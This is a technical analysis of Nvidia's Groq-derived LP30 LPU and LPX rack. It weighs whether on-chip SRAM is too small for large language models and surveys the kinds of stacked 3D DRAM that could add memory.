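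The compiler can predict when data will arrive from memory even if it can't predict the address, because a read takes the same time anywhere in a memory slice. For example, the slices have a gather instruction that reads from addresses computed while the program runs. The main restriction is that each slice has two banks and can read and write in the same cycle only if the two operations use different banks. The compiler avoids conflicts by choosing where to put the data. DRAM has more such restrictions, including open rows and refresh, so adding it to this design is harder than adding more SRAM.

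### From the first LPU to the LP30

The LP30 is a scaled-up version of the 2020 design. Nvidia's March 2026 technical description shows the same kinds of units and the same 320-byte lists. Patel and colleagues describe the layout as very similar to the first LPU's, with much of the area going to SRAM and very little to matrix multiplication. The chip has 500 MB of SRAM, a little over twice as much as the first LPU. It performs 1.2 quadrillion operations a second (1.2 petaflops) on eight-bit floating-point numbers, while the first LPU performed about 750 trillion a second on eight-bit integers.

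Nvidia gives the LP30's SRAM bandwidth as 150 TB/s per chip and 40 PB/s for a rack of 256 chips, which works out at about 156 TB/s per chip. The 150 TB/s figure is probably more accurate, since 256 chips at that rate total 38.4 PB/s, which Nvidia may have rounded up to 40. For the first LPU, Abts and colleagues count 320 bytes per cycle from each of 176 banks, or about 56 TB/s at a clock rate of 1 GHz.

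The table compares both chips with a Rubin GPU, Nvidia's current AI GPU, which works alongside the LP30. Tom's Hardware gives the GPU's memory capacity, and 3DTested's *Nvidia Groq 3 LPU and Groq LPX racks join Rubin platform* gives its bandwidth.

| | First LPU | LP30 | Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | SRAM | SRAM | HBM4 |
| Capacity | 230 MB | 500 MB | 288 GB |
| Bandwidth | 56 TB/s | 150 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
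| Full reads per second | about 240,000 | 300,000 | 76 |

A Rubin GPU holds 576 times as much data as an LP30 but delivers it at about a seventh of the speed. Reading its whole memory once takes 13 milliseconds, compared with about 3 microseconds for the LP30. Memory bandwidth is hardly a limit for models that fit in the LP30's on-chip memory, but the largest models need thousands of these chips to fit.

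The LP30 also has unusually high memory bandwidth for its arithmetic speed. It can do about 8 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, compared with about 560 for the baseline chip in the study by Davies and colleagues. Decode takes two operations per weight for each token, so with one-byte weights an LP30 reaches its arithmetic limit when about four tokens share each weight it reads. The baseline chip would need about 280. LPUs therefore gain little from serving many users at once, while GPUs gain a great deal, so an LPU works best when serving a few users very quickly.

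### 256 chips on one schedule

An LPX rack holds 256 LP30 chips, which together provide 128 GB of SRAM and 315 petaflops of eight-bit arithmetic. Nvidia showed the rack in March with 32 trays of eight chips each. Patel and colleagues expected the production version to have 16 chips per tray, with the same number of chips per rack. Direct links connect the chips, and Tom's Hardware reports a chip-to-chip latency of 350 nanoseconds. Up to four racks can be joined, for a total of 1,024 chips.

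Spreading a model over so many chips works only if they can exchange results quickly. One method is tensor parallelism, in which several chips each compute part of the same layer and then combine their results. In an August 2026 account of the rack, Nvidia divides the time for each exchange into the delay before the first bit arrives and the time to transfer the rest. The transfer takes most of the time when there are many users, because the messages are large, but with one user the messages are tiny, so the initial delay takes most of the time and can cancel out everything gained by dividing the work.

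Much of that delay normally comes from coordination. One chip sends a request, another confirms that it is ready, and the network resolves any conflict with other traffic. *A Software Defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor For Large Scale Machine Learning* (2022) describes how Groq avoided these steps by extending fixed timing from one chip to many. The compiler plans which link each piece of data will use and in which clock cycle. A chip then sends the data as soon as it is ready, without a request, and the receiving chip uses it in the cycle it arrives. Each chip can also forward data for others, so the chips can be connected without separate switches.

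The chips' clocks drift slightly apart, and a protocol on the links corrects for this. The compiler can also overlap sending with computing. A chip can send each group of 320 results as soon as it has computed them, without waiting for the whole matrix multiplication to finish.

### How LPUs and GPUs share decode

Nvidia sells the LPX rack as an addition to its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs, and the two can divide the work in several ways. If the model and its KV cache fit into SRAM, the GPUs can process the prompt, hand over the cache and leave all of decode to the LPUs. For larger models, the two racks share decode itself, layer by layer:

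1. The GPUs process the prompt and store the KV cache in their HBM.
2. To produce a token, the GPUs compute the attention part of the first layer, which requires reading the cache.
3. They send the result, a list of several thousand numbers, to the LPUs. In a mixture-of-experts model, it goes to the chips that hold the experts chosen for this token.
4. The LPUs compute the feed-forward part with weights from their SRAM and send the output back.
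5. The GPUs combine the outputs and begin the next layer. After the last layer, the software picks a token and the loop starts again.

This is called attention–FFN (feed-forward network) disaggregation. Patel and colleagues trace it to two earlier systems, MegaScale-Infer and Step-3, and explain why the two parts are separated. Attention needs the growing KV cache, so it requires a lot of memory and is hard to plan in advance. The feed-forward part depends only on its input and unchanging weights, so it suits a chip with a fixed schedule and little memory.

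The GPUs also benefit, because without the feed-forward weights they have more HBM for KV caches and can serve more conversations at once. In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert then receives more tokens at a time, so the LPUs use each weight they read for more tokens.

The choice of experts is harder to fit into a fixed schedule, because the router makes it only while the model is running. Nvidia's speakers acknowledged this at Hot Chips and presented a method for putting such changing work on a static schedule, according to ServeTheHome. The GPUs also don't share the LPUs' clock. An FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture, passes data between the two and translates the LPUs' own link protocol into Ethernet, the standard network that leads to the GPUs.

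Moving data between the GPUs and LPUs takes time. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so a speed of 1,000 tokens a second per user would leave 12.5 microseconds per layer for attention, the feed-forward part and the round trip. To keep both kinds of chip busy, Nvidia divides the users' tokens into small batches, so the GPUs can compute attention for one batch while the LPUs work on another. This raises total output but doesn't shorten any individual user's wait, because each token still has to make every trip.

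Nvidia projects that the combination will produce up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as its GB200 NVL72 rack when each user gets 400 tokens a second. The projection is for a model with 2 trillion weights and a context of 400,000 tokens. The GB200 belongs to the previous GPU generation, so some of that gain comes from the newer GPUs rather than the LPUs. ServeTheHome's account of Nvidia's performance curves describes a more modest gain of up to fivefold in speed per user, with total output per watt dropping as more of the work moves to the LPUs. GPUs alone remain more efficient when users can accept slower output.

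### Draft models and the DRAM already in the rack

LPUs can also speed up a large model without storing any of it. In speculative decoding, an LPX rack can run a small draft model, which proposes tokens, while the GPUs run the large model, which checks them. The racks need to exchange only the proposed tokens and the results of the checks, which is far less traffic than an exchange in every layer. Each side keeps its own KV cache.

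Patel and colleagues point out that a single feed-forward network takes up some hundreds of megabytes on the LPUs and needs no cache, whereas a draft model takes up tens of gigabytes and has to read a growing cache. They connect this need to the DRAM already in the LPX rack. Each FPGA serves eight LPUs and can have up to 256 GB of DDR5, which comes to about 8 TB per rack, 64 times the SRAM. Nvidia's product page gives 12 TB, which matches the total if each group of eight LPUs also has the 128 GB that Nvidia lists for the host processor.

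Each LPU reaches this DRAM through an FPGA. Patel and colleagues describe one link of 100 gigabits per second (12.5 GB/s) from each LPU to its FPGA, while the LPU's own SRAM is 12,000 times as fast. Even with all 256 links in use, the rack could read only 3.2 TB/s from the DDR5, less than a sixth of what one Rubin GPU gets from its HBM.

Patel and colleagues suggest that customers could keep the KV cache in the DDR5 if they want the LPX rack to do all of decode. But reading the 42.9 GB cache of a 128,000-token conversation with Llama 3 70B through these links for every token would limit the rack to about 75 tokens a second, which a GPU system can match. The DDR5 is more useful for data that the LPUs need only occasionally, such as the caches of conversations waiting for the user's next message. The LP30 lacks DRAM that it can read quickly enough to use for every token, and stacking could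 provide it.

### The test shown at Hot Chips

The first outside measurement of the LPX rack came in August 2026 from Artificial Analysis, which compares the speed and quality of AI services. With prompts of 100,000 tokens, the rack ran Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model with 31 billion weights, at a median speed of 3,431 tokens a second. The next-fastest public service for the same model reached 870, about a quarter as many. ServeTheHome thought this service probably ran on Cerebras's CS-3, which also relies on large amounts of SRAM.

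The two results were measured under different conditions. Tom's Hardware reports that Artificial Analysis sent 50 requests to the LPX system, one at a time, and took the median. Nvidia ran the system privately in its own data centre, with no other users, while the public services were also handling other customers' requests. The fourfold lead therefore shows how fast the hardware can be for one user, and a shared LPX service may not be four times as fast as its competitors.

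Prompt length made almost no difference to the speed. The median was 3,382 tokens a second with prompts of 10,000 tokens, slightly lower than with 100,000. On a GPU, the larger cache from a longer prompt would usually slow decode. Here the cache was spread over SRAM with so much bandwidth that reading it hardly slowed decode at all.

The type of text had a larger effect. On a set of coding questions, Nvidia measured a median of 4,767 tokens a second with the same model. With a fixed schedule, every token should take the same time whatever the text, so the system was probably using speculative decoding, which works better on predictable text such as code. Nvidia doesn't mention speculative decoding for this test. Differences in how the two tests counted tokens could explain part of the gap. At Hot Chips, Nvidia also demonstrated 10,996 tokens a second, but its speaker, Igor Arsovski, described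 that number as "self-reported".

Memory bandwidth can't have been the main limit in the Artificial Analysis test. At 3,431 tokens a second, each token takes about 290 microseconds. At one byte per weight, 62 LP30 chips can hold the model and together read all of it in a little over 3 microseconds. Most of the remaining time probably went into moving data through the chips and between them, layer after layer. A trip from one chip to another takes 350 nanoseconds, so 290 microseconds is enough for about 830 trips in a row. This suggests that an LPU could give up some bandwidth in the reported change of memory without becoming much slower for a single user.

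That conclusion depends on how Nvidia divided the model among the chips. If the chips had worked in turn, each on its own layers, only one chip's bandwidth would have been in use at any moment, and reading the weights would have taken about 207 microseconds per token. Nvidia reports that it used extensive tensor parallelism, so many chips were reading at once and the actual time should be much lower.

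The test leaves out most of what a buyer would want to know. It ran one request at a time, so it didn't measure total output, which is needed to work out the cost or energy per token. Gemma 4 31B is small enough to fit in one rack with plenty of room for its cache. The test didn't cover models with a trillion weights or more, for which Nvidia recommends sharing each layer with GPUs. The only figures for that arrangement are Nvidia's projections. Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* likewise describes the economics, the range of models, utilisation and integration with Vera Rubin as the larger test still to come.

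Artificial Analysis has since changed its method, so its newer results aren't directly comparable. It has tested every service under concurrent load since 3 November 2026, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. It also now includes the wait for the first token when it calculates speed, which can matter a great deal with long prompts. At the LPX rack's measured speed of 3,431 tokens a second, a 5,000-token answer takes about 1.5 seconds. If processing the prompt took another second, the new method would give about 2,000 tokens a second.

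Results from ordinary customers should be more informative. When the LPX rack entered full production, Nvidia named Nebius as the first AI cloud to adopt it. According to 财联社's *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产* (2026), Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, said Nebius would put the racks into service later that year, next to Vera Rubin systems. He expected cloud companies to charge more for the faster tokens. Groq also expects to be among the first users and is working with Dell to install its racks. Jensen Huang has said he would give LPUs about a quarter of the data centre space meant for coding and fill the rest with Vera Rubin systems.

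## The argument that on-chip SRAM is too small

The argument for giving the LPU a denser memory has three premises: a system's memory must hold the weights it serves, SRAM won't become much denser, and adding chips to make up for this costs too much. 전's Korean report mentions only capacity as a motive. A day later, IT之家 added that SRAM gains little density from newer manufacturing processes. Ma and Patterson had argued in January 2026 that SRAM alone was a plausible choice when Groq and its competitor Cerebras started about a decade ago, but that language models soon became too large for it.

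### How many chips a model needs

An LP30 holds 0.5 GB, so the smallest number of chips that can hold a model is

$$\text{chips} \ge \frac{\text{weights} \times \text{bits per weight} / 8}{0.5 \times 10^9}$$

The table gives the results for models of several sizes, with the number of 256-chip racks in brackets.

| Model | Weights | Chips at 8 bits | Chips at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 62 (0.2) | 31 (0.1) |
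| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 (3.2) | 405 (1.6) |
| A trillion-weight model | 1 trillion | 2,000 (7.8) | 1,000 (3.9) |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 (21.9) | 2,800 (10.9) |

Tom's Hardware also arrives at 62 chips for Gemma 4 31B, the model in the Hot Chips test. A trillion eight-bit weights need 2,000 LPUs but would fit in the memory of four Rubin GPUs. Nvidia directly links at most four LPX racks, which together have 512 GB of SRAM. At four bits each, a trillion weights take up 500 GB, leaving 12 GB for everything else, including the scaling factors that four-bit formats store with the weights.

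These counts are minimums, because the KV cache, intermediate results and the program also take up SRAM. According to Patel and Singh, running Llama 70B took about 576 first-generation LPUs in roughly nine racks. At one byte per weight, 304 of those chips could have held the weights. If the LP30 also needed about 1.9 times its minimum, a trillion-weight model would take almost 3,800 chips.

Smaller number formats reduce the number of chips a model needs, but models have grown faster than formats have shrunk. GPT-3 took up 350 GB in 2020 at two bytes per weight, and Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 TB at half a byte. GPT-3 would have needed about 1,500 of the first LPUs, while Kimi K3 needs 2,800 LP30s, even though each weight is a quarter of the size and each chip holds twice as much. The LP35 will support Nvidia's four-bit format, which nearly halves the number of chips needed compared with eight bits.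 But a four-bit weight can be halved only twice more before it is a single bit.

A better objection is that GPUs can hold part of the model. When GPUs and LPUs share decode, the GPUs keep the attention weights, which are about a third of the total in a conventional model. That share is much smaller in a mixture-of-experts model, because most of the weights are in the experts. In Mixtral 8x7B, for example, the experts contain about 45 billion of the 47 billion weights, so the LPUs would still need room for nearly the whole model.

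The GPUs could also hold some of the experts, but a layer isn't finished until all of a token's experts have produced their outputs. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts for each token in a layer. If the LPUs held 90% of the experts and the router picked evenly, all 16 would be on LPUs in fewer than one layer in five. In the other layers, the token would have to wait for a GPU. Routers pick some experts more often than others, so an operator could make these waits less frequent by putting the most-used experts on the LPUs.

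Speculative decoding avoids the problem because the LPUs hold only a draft model. A 30 GB draft model fits in 60 chips. But the GPUs still run the large model. At the usual 1.5 to 2 tokens per step, the system is at most about twice as fast as the GPUs alone. To run a large model at the LPU's full speed, an operator has to put most of the model's weights on LPUs.

### SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking

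Chipmakers introduce a new manufacturing process every two to three years. For decades, each one shrank SRAM cells along with the rest of the chip, but that has changed. The table shows the area of the densest standard SRAM cell in recent processes from TSMC and in Intel's 18A.

| Process | Volume production | Cell area |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N5 | 2020 | 0.021 µm² |
| TSMC N3 | 2022 | 0.0199 µm² |
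| TSMC N3E | 2023 | 0.021 µm² |
| TSMC N2 | 2025 | 0.021 µm² |
| Intel 18A | 2025 | 0.021 µm² |

The original N3 shrank the SRAM cell by only 5%, and N3E, a slightly relaxed version of the same process, returned it to its previous size. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022), which covers the conference where TSMC presented these figures, concluded that SRAM scaling seemed to have "completely collapsed". Logic, the circuits that do the computing, was still shrinking. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm Node*, the N3 processes fit 1.6 to 1.7 times as much logic into the same area as N5. A chip that is mostly SRAM therefore gains much less from a new process than one that is mostly arithmetic units.

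TSMC does report a higher SRAM density for N2, at 38.1 million bits per square millimetre, which is 10% more than the previous process according to LaPedus (2025), in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*. The gain came from the circuits around the cells. Each bit line needs circuits to read and write its cells, so having fewer, longer lines reduces the area these circuits take up. TSMC could attach 512 cells to a line instead of 256 because N2's transistors leak less when they are off.

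There is little more to gain this way. If cells of 0.021 µm² covered the whole area, a square millimetre would hold 47.6 million bits. TSMC's design already reaches 80% of that, so removing every surrounding circuit would increase density by only a quarter. A later TSMC design for the same process, listed by the VLSI Symposium (2026), has 37.4 million bits per square millimetre, slightly fewer than the first. The VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026) reports that A16, a TSMC process that follows N2, is up to 10% denser than N2P, an improved N2. TSMC measured that on an Arm processor core, which contains a lot of logic, so the gain for SRAM may be smaller.

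Before TSMC presented its paper, Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gave a more optimistic cell area of 0.0175 µm² for N2. This was probably estimated from the density of 38 million bits per square millimetre, which gives almost exactly that area if the surrounding circuits take up the same share of space as in N3E. TSMC's own figure of 0.021 µm² is the one to use.

The LPU's SRAM grew from 230 MB in the first chip to 500 MB in the LP30, but Patel and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the move from an old GlobalFoundries 14-nanometre-class process to Samsung's SF4. That move spanned several process generations, starting from a time when SRAM cells were still shrinking. The LP40 would move from SF4 to TSMC's N3P, a refinement of N3E, so it is unlikely to gain as much. It also can't be much larger than the LP30, which is already close to the largest area that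 a lithography machine can expose at once, about 858 mm².

Designers still have some room to add SRAM. At the density of TSMC's N2 design, the LP30's 4 billion bits would fit into about 105 mm², a small part of the chip. An 858 mm² chip containing only this SRAM would hold about 4.1 GB, eight times as much as the LP30. An LPU can't come close to this, because it also needs space for arithmetic units, links, and the circuits surrounding each of the many SRAM blocks that it reads at the same time. Even with 4.1 GB per chip, storing a trillion eight-bit weights would take 245 chips.

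### Stacking SRAM

Stacking could also increase SRAM capacity. Since 2022, AMD has used 3D V-Cache, which bonds extra SRAM on top of a processor to enlarge its cache. In *NVIDIA’s Next-Gen Feynman GPUs Could See the Inclusion of Groq’s LPU Units*, Zuhair reported a rumour that Nvidia would do something similar with its Feynman GPU. A GPU commentator known as AGF expected Nvidia to bond Groq's LPU dies, with large banks of SRAM, onto the GPU.

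The reasoning behind the rumour is sound. If SRAM cells are no smaller in A16 than in an older process, putting them on an A16 die wastes expensive silicon. The manufacturer can instead make the SRAM on a cheaper process and bond it to the processor with many short connections. But the rumour is one commentator's opinion, and Nvidia's March 2026 roadmap lists the LP40 as a separate chip that works alongside the Feynman GPU.

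Kim Joungho, a professor at KAIST in Korea who worked on the first generation of HBM with SK hynix, has proposed much larger stacks. As 卜 reported in *HBM之父金正浩：AI的本质是内存，GPU真正工作的时间只有10%*, Kim would fill whole 12-inch wafers with SRAM and stack 12 to 16 of them, raising the capacity from 100 GB to as much as 1,600 GB. The figure of 100 GB per wafer is realistic, since a wafer at the density of TSMC's N2 design would hold over 300 GB. His claim that SRAM is about 1,000 times as fast as DRAM is harder to accept, because the SRAM-based LP30 has only about seven times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin GPU, which uses DRAM.

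Kim's density gives a rough idea of what stacking could do for an LPU. At 100 GB per wafer, a layer the size of the largest possible chip holds about 1.2 GB. To fit a trillion eight-bit weights into one rack, each of the 256 chips needs 3.9 GB. An LP30 with three such layers on top would have 4.1 GB. This would be difficult to make, but it isn't absurd. It would also keep the LPU's simple timing, because SRAM needs no refresh and has no rows to open.

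Stacked SRAM is expensive because stacking doesn't reduce the silicon needed for each bit, though it does bring the memory closer and reduce the number of packages. Those three layers add three chips' worth of SRAM to every LPU. DRAM takes about a tenth of the area per bit, so one layer could hold about as much as ten layers of SRAM.

Power and heat also get worse with every layer. Kim says power delivery is the hardest part of his design, which would need thousands of amperes for the GPU and the memory above it. SRAM uses some power even when idle because its transistors leak current, which matters for a memory that mostly stores inactive experts.

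### What extra chips cost

Groq increased total memory by adding chips rather than adding memory to each chip. Every 0.5 GB therefore comes with arithmetic units, links and a share of a board, a power supply and a cooling system. According to xpu.pub, Groq needs several racks to do the work of a single GPU card on large models.

Mixture-of-experts models make particularly poor use of this hardware. Kimi K3 reads less than 4% of its weights for each token, so with a single user, more than 96% of the SRAM that holds the weights goes unused for that token. Even with many users, a rarely used expert takes up as much SRAM as one used for nearly every token.

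Patel and Singh estimate that the 576-chip system, which produced about 300 tokens a second per user, uses 1 to 3 joules per token. With only one user, that would be 300 to 900 watts in total, or less than 2 watts per chip. A large processor uses far more than that, so the estimate must assume that many users share the system. With few users, each token takes much more energy.

Using more chips also adds communication time. Ma and Patterson point out that a system with more memory per chip needs fewer chips, so messages travel a shorter distance.

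In the LPX rack, as Patel and colleagues describe it, each LPU has a direct link to the 15 others in its tray and to one LPU in each of the other 15 trays. A message can therefore reach any chip in the rack in at most two steps of 350 nanoseconds each, or about 0.7 microseconds. Links between racks form a chain, so messages that leave the rack need more steps. If a model has 80 layers and each layer needs one exchange, two more steps per exchange add 56 microseconds to every token, about a fifth of the 290 microseconds the system took per token in the Hot Chips test.

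Eight racks would exceed the four that Nvidia links directly. The system could still work if the GPUs coordinated it, because each group of racks can hold different layers or experts and exchange data with the GPUs over Ethernet. But the LPUs alone could no longer run the whole model on one schedule.

The KV cache is the other problem. Patel and colleagues write that weights quickly fill the SRAM and leave little room for the cache, which grows with every user. At one byte per weight, Llama 3 70B leaves 58 GB free on a single LPX rack. With two bytes per cached value, that is enough for 43 conversations of 4K tokens, but only one of 128K tokens. Each further 128K-token conversation would need 86 LP30s for its cache alone.

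Moving the cache to the GPUs, as Nvidia does for large models, solves this but adds a round trip in every layer. Compressed caches like DeepSeek's would also help a lot. The limit most affects a stand-alone LPU system, which Patel and colleagues consider uneconomical for serving tokens at scale.

### What customers pay for speed

Patel and colleagues add that very fast tokens can sell at a large premium, so a system that produces few tokens can be profitable if the price is high enough. This is the main defence of the SRAM design.

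Nvidia makes its case for the LPX rack with a set of assumed prices, which appear to be per million tokens:

| Tier | Price | Model | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Qwen-3, 235 billion weights | 32K tokens |
| Medium | $3 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 128K |
| High | $6 | GPT-MoE, 2 trillion | 128K |
| Premium | $45 | GPT-MoE, 2 trillion | 400K |
| Ultra | $150 | GPT-MoE, 2 trillion | 400K |

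At these prices, an operator can earn the same revenue in the ultra tier with one twenty-fifth as many tokens as in the high tier. xpu.pub puts the ultra tier's speed at 1,000 tokens a second. A user who received tokens continuously at that speed would pay $540 an hour, which could fund a lot of SRAM. Nvidia projects that adding LPX racks to Vera Rubin can bring in ten times as much revenue per watt.

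These are a seller's assumptions, and the higher prices for this hardware are still untested in the market. There are signs of demand, though. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early* cites supply-chain reports that the manufacturer Foxconn will deliver 6,000 LPX racks in 2026 and another 10,000 in 2027, which fits the article's figures of 1.5 and 2.5 million LPUs. But full production only began in August, and 6,000 racks in five months would be faster than the rate forecast for 2027, so the 2026 figure may be too high. Deliveries on this scale would still show that buyers want LPUs even with 0.5 GB each.

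Nvidia's tiers also weaken the objection. The highest prices are for a model with 2 trillion weights and a context of 400,000 tokens, so the customers who would pay most for speed also need the most memory. At eight bits per weight, that model would take 4,000 LP30s, or almost 16 racks. The best measured result for the LPX rack comes from a model about 1/65 the size. A premium for speed can justify paying for SRAM, but it gives an operator no reason to prefer chips with so little memory. If a denser memory kept most of the speed, the same customers would pay the same prices for tokens, and the operator would need fewer racks.

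### More memory per chip, but not necessarily stacked DRAM

All three premises hold up reasonably well, at least for models with hundreds of billions of weights or more. Fitting a model into one rack takes 3.9 GB per chip for a trillion weights at eight bits, 5.5 GB for Kimi K3 at four bits, and 7.8 GB for Nvidia's 2-trillion-weight example at eight bits. These amounts are roughly 8 to 16 times the LP30's memory, not counting the KV cache.

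Nvidia could accept this argument and still keep the SRAM. SRAM is the best place for data that the chip uses constantly, such as intermediate results, and it is too small only for data that takes up a lot of space. An LPU could keep its 500 MB of SRAM and add a second, larger memory for the weights.

For that second memory, Nvidia could place HBM beside the LPU, as it does with its GPUs, instead of stacking DRAM on the processor. Ma and Patterson also describe high-bandwidth flash, a proposed stack of flash chips that would hold 512 GB and deliver about 1.6 TB/s. Frequent writes wear out flash, but weights don't change while the model runs. Flash reads take microseconds, though, which is slow when a chip running an 80-layer model at 1,000 tokens a second has only 12.5 microseconds per layer. If the order of the weights is known in advance, the compiler could schedule those reads early, but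 not for experts that the router hasn't chosen yet.

DRAM has scaling problems too. Ma and Patterson note that the largest DRAM chips used to quadruple in capacity every three to six years, while the latest fourfold increase, from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, will take more than ten. HBM also became 35% more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025, partly because taller stacks are harder to make. DRAM is so much denser than SRAM that it remains the better choice for capacity, but moving to it wouldn't give the LPU a memory whose capacity keeps growing quickly.

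The strongest reason for stacking DRAM on the processor is bandwidth. Eight HBM4 stacks around an LPU would provide far more capacity than the models above need, but only about 16 TB/s of bandwidth, compared with 150 TB/s from the LP30's SRAM. The chip would read its weights about as slowly as a GPU does. At the August forum in Seoul, according to 최, Joo Young-pyo of SK hynix called stacking almost the only way to make bandwidth grow in proportion to a chip's area. SK hynix wants to sell such memory, but a chip's area does grow faster than its edges, which supports his claim.

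## Four technologies that are called 3D DRAM

People use the term "3D DRAM" for four technologies: 3DS, HBM, DRAM-on-logic and monolithic 3D DRAM. In 3DS and HBM, the manufacturer stacks finished DRAM chips and places the stack away from the processor. In DRAM-on-logic, which SK hynix wants to sell, the DRAM sits on top of the processor. Monolithic 3D DRAM is a single chip with many layers of memory cells. The Korean report names 3DS, but the plan it describes would make little sense with 3DS and much more sense with DRAM-on-logic.

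### TSVs, solder and hybrid bonding

A chip normally has its transistors and wiring on one face, and the rest of its thickness is plain silicon. To bring a signal out on the other face, the manufacturer etches a narrow hole, coats its wall with an insulator and fills it with copper. This connection is called a through-silicon via (TSV). The manufacturer also grinds the chip very thin so that the hole doesn't have to be deep. Each TSV takes up area that could hold memory cells, so adding connections reduces the chip's capacity.

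A TSV ends at the surface of its chip, where a tiny bump of solder usually joins it to the next chip. These bumps are typically spaced 40 micrometres (µm) apart, so a square millimetre fits 625 of them. If they were much closer together, melting solder could spread sideways and connect neighbouring bumps.

For hybrid bonding, the manufacturer polishes the two surfaces to be joined until they are almost perfectly flat. Each surface has small copper pads set into an insulator. The insulators stick when they touch, and heating then makes the copper expand and fuse. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives a spacing of 3 µm, or about 110,000 connections per square millimetre. At that density, all 2,048 data connections of an HBM4 stack would fit into 0.02 square millimetres.

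Two chips bonded face to face can exchange signals without TSVs because their wiring meets at the joint, but a third chip needs TSVs through the middle chip to reach the bottom one. A mention of TSVs in a news report isn't enough alone to identify the technology, because 3DS, HBM, and DRAM-on-logic with more than one layer of DRAM all use them.

### 3DS puts more memory behind the same pins

JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, uses "3DS" for "3D stacked" versions of ordinary DRAM. Its *Addendum No. 1 to JESD79-4, 3D Stacked DRAM* (2021) specifies the DDR4 version, including the electrical characteristics and the signal on each solder ball of the package.

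A 3DS package contains several DRAM dies joined by TSVs, but it connects to the rest of the computer much like a single DRAM chip. The memory controller, the circuit that sends requests to the memory, adds a chip identifier to each command. According to JEDEC's *DDR5 DIMM Labels* (2023), the stack decodes this identifier to select one of its dies. The controller can then treat the dies as separate "logical ranks", and the module holds more data.

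The number of data pins stays the same, and only one die in a stack can use them at a time. A 64 GB module of DDR5-6400 delivers 51 GB/s, so reading all of it takes 1.25 seconds. Replacing each die with a stack of four would increase the module's capacity to 256 GB, but it would still deliver at most 51 GB/s, so a full read would take 5 seconds. The stack can prepare data in one die while another is sending, which helps the module get closer to its maximum bandwidth but doesn't raise that maximum.

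3DS memory usually sits on a module in a socket on the circuit board, a few centimetres from the processor. It suits servers that need a lot of memory and can't fit more modules. It is also an established product. *DDR5 Memory Standard* (2022), a summary by the memory-module maker Kingston, lists "3DS TSV" among the standard package types for DDR5.

### HBM gives each stack a wide connection

HBM also consists of DRAM dies joined by TSVs, usually with solder bumps between them. The dies sit on a base die that handles communication with the processor. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a Micron stack from a disassembled server with Nvidia GPUs. The stack has twelve 24-gigabit DRAM dies on a base die, for a total of 36 GB. HBM is on sale, and most large AI processors use it.

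HBM differs from 3DS mainly in the width of its external connection. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, divided into 32 independent channels, according to JEDEC's announcement on Business Wire. Each channel has 64 data connections, as many as a DDR5 module, so one stack is as wide as 32 modules. Each connection is also 25% faster than in DDR5-6400, so the stack has 40 times the bandwidth of one DDR5-6400 module.

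The industry calls this 2.5D packaging, as heise's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* notes, because the stack and the processor are still side by side on their interposer. According to *DeepStack* (2026), a study of accelerators with stacked DRAM, the circuits that drive the interface take up tens of square millimetres on the processor.

### DRAM-on-logic uses the whole face of the processor

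In DRAM-on-logic, the manufacturer joins one or more DRAM dies directly to the processor, above or below it. The connections between them can then be anywhere on the face of the chip, not only near its edges.

This changes the processor's layout. Li and colleagues describe a chip with many cores, each with its own share of the DRAM directly above it, so the memory controllers are spread across the chip too. A core can read its own share over a very short path, but it needs the on-chip network to get data from another core's share. Software therefore has to put each weight above the core that will use it, or spend time moving data across the chip.

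Li and colleagues put the bandwidth per area at about ten times that of HBM. The connections are far more than ten times as dense as HBM's, so the DRAM presumably limits the bandwidth, since its banks can supply only so much data at once. An extra DRAM die can raise bandwidth as well as capacity if it has its own data paths to the processor, whereas in a 3DS package it adds only capacity.

SK hynix calls its version "3D stacked DRAM". At a trade fair in Seoul on 14 October 2026, its head of development, Ahn Hyun, described it as DRAM placed directly on a GPU or NPU (a processor for neural networks) and connected with TSVs. The company wants it to have tens of times as many data connections as HBM, as 권 (2026) reported in *안현 SK하이닉스 사장 "3D 적층 D램·HBF로 AI 메모리 병목 해결"*.

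Ahn mentioned only TSVs, but the target almost requires hybrid bonding. A GPU with eight HBM4 stacks has 16,384 data connections. If "tens of times" means at least twenty times as many as such a GPU has, the new memory needs at least about 330,000. Solder bumps 40 µm apart would take up 524 square millimetres for that many connections, more than half the area of the largest chip that can be made in one piece, and the memory would also need connections for power. At the density in the study by Li and colleagues, hybrid bonding would need 3 square millimetres. SK hynix's Joo Young-pyo had named hybrid bonding as the joining method in his August talk, according to 최.

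Li and colleagues describe multi-layer DRAM-on-logic as commercially deployed. They compared their simulator with measurements of a real chip from their industry partners and found errors of at most 8.57%. Some of them work for Xi'an UniIC and Houmo AI, two Chinese chip companies, so they know the technology first-hand but have an interest in presenting it as mature. But SK hynix is still developing its version. On 22 October, Myung Seok-ju, who leads an AI memory marketing team there, called stacking DRAM on an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU a "much harder" technology, according to 권 (2026), in *[아이포럼 2026] SK하이닉스, AI '공급의 벽' 첫 제시…"수요 감당 어려워"*.

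### Monolithic 3D DRAM stacks cells inside one chip

The three technologies above all stack dies whose memory cells lie in a single layer. Monolithic 3D DRAM would have many layers of cells in one die, much as modern flash memory does. The manufacturer would build these layers together on one wafer, so they would need no TSVs or bonding between them.

Monolithic 3D DRAM is meant to keep increasing the number of bits per chip when cells in a single layer can't shrink much further. Those cells use tall, narrow capacitors that become harder to make with each generation. A typical monolithic design lays the capacitor on its side, so each cell covers much more area, but many cells can be stacked in that area.

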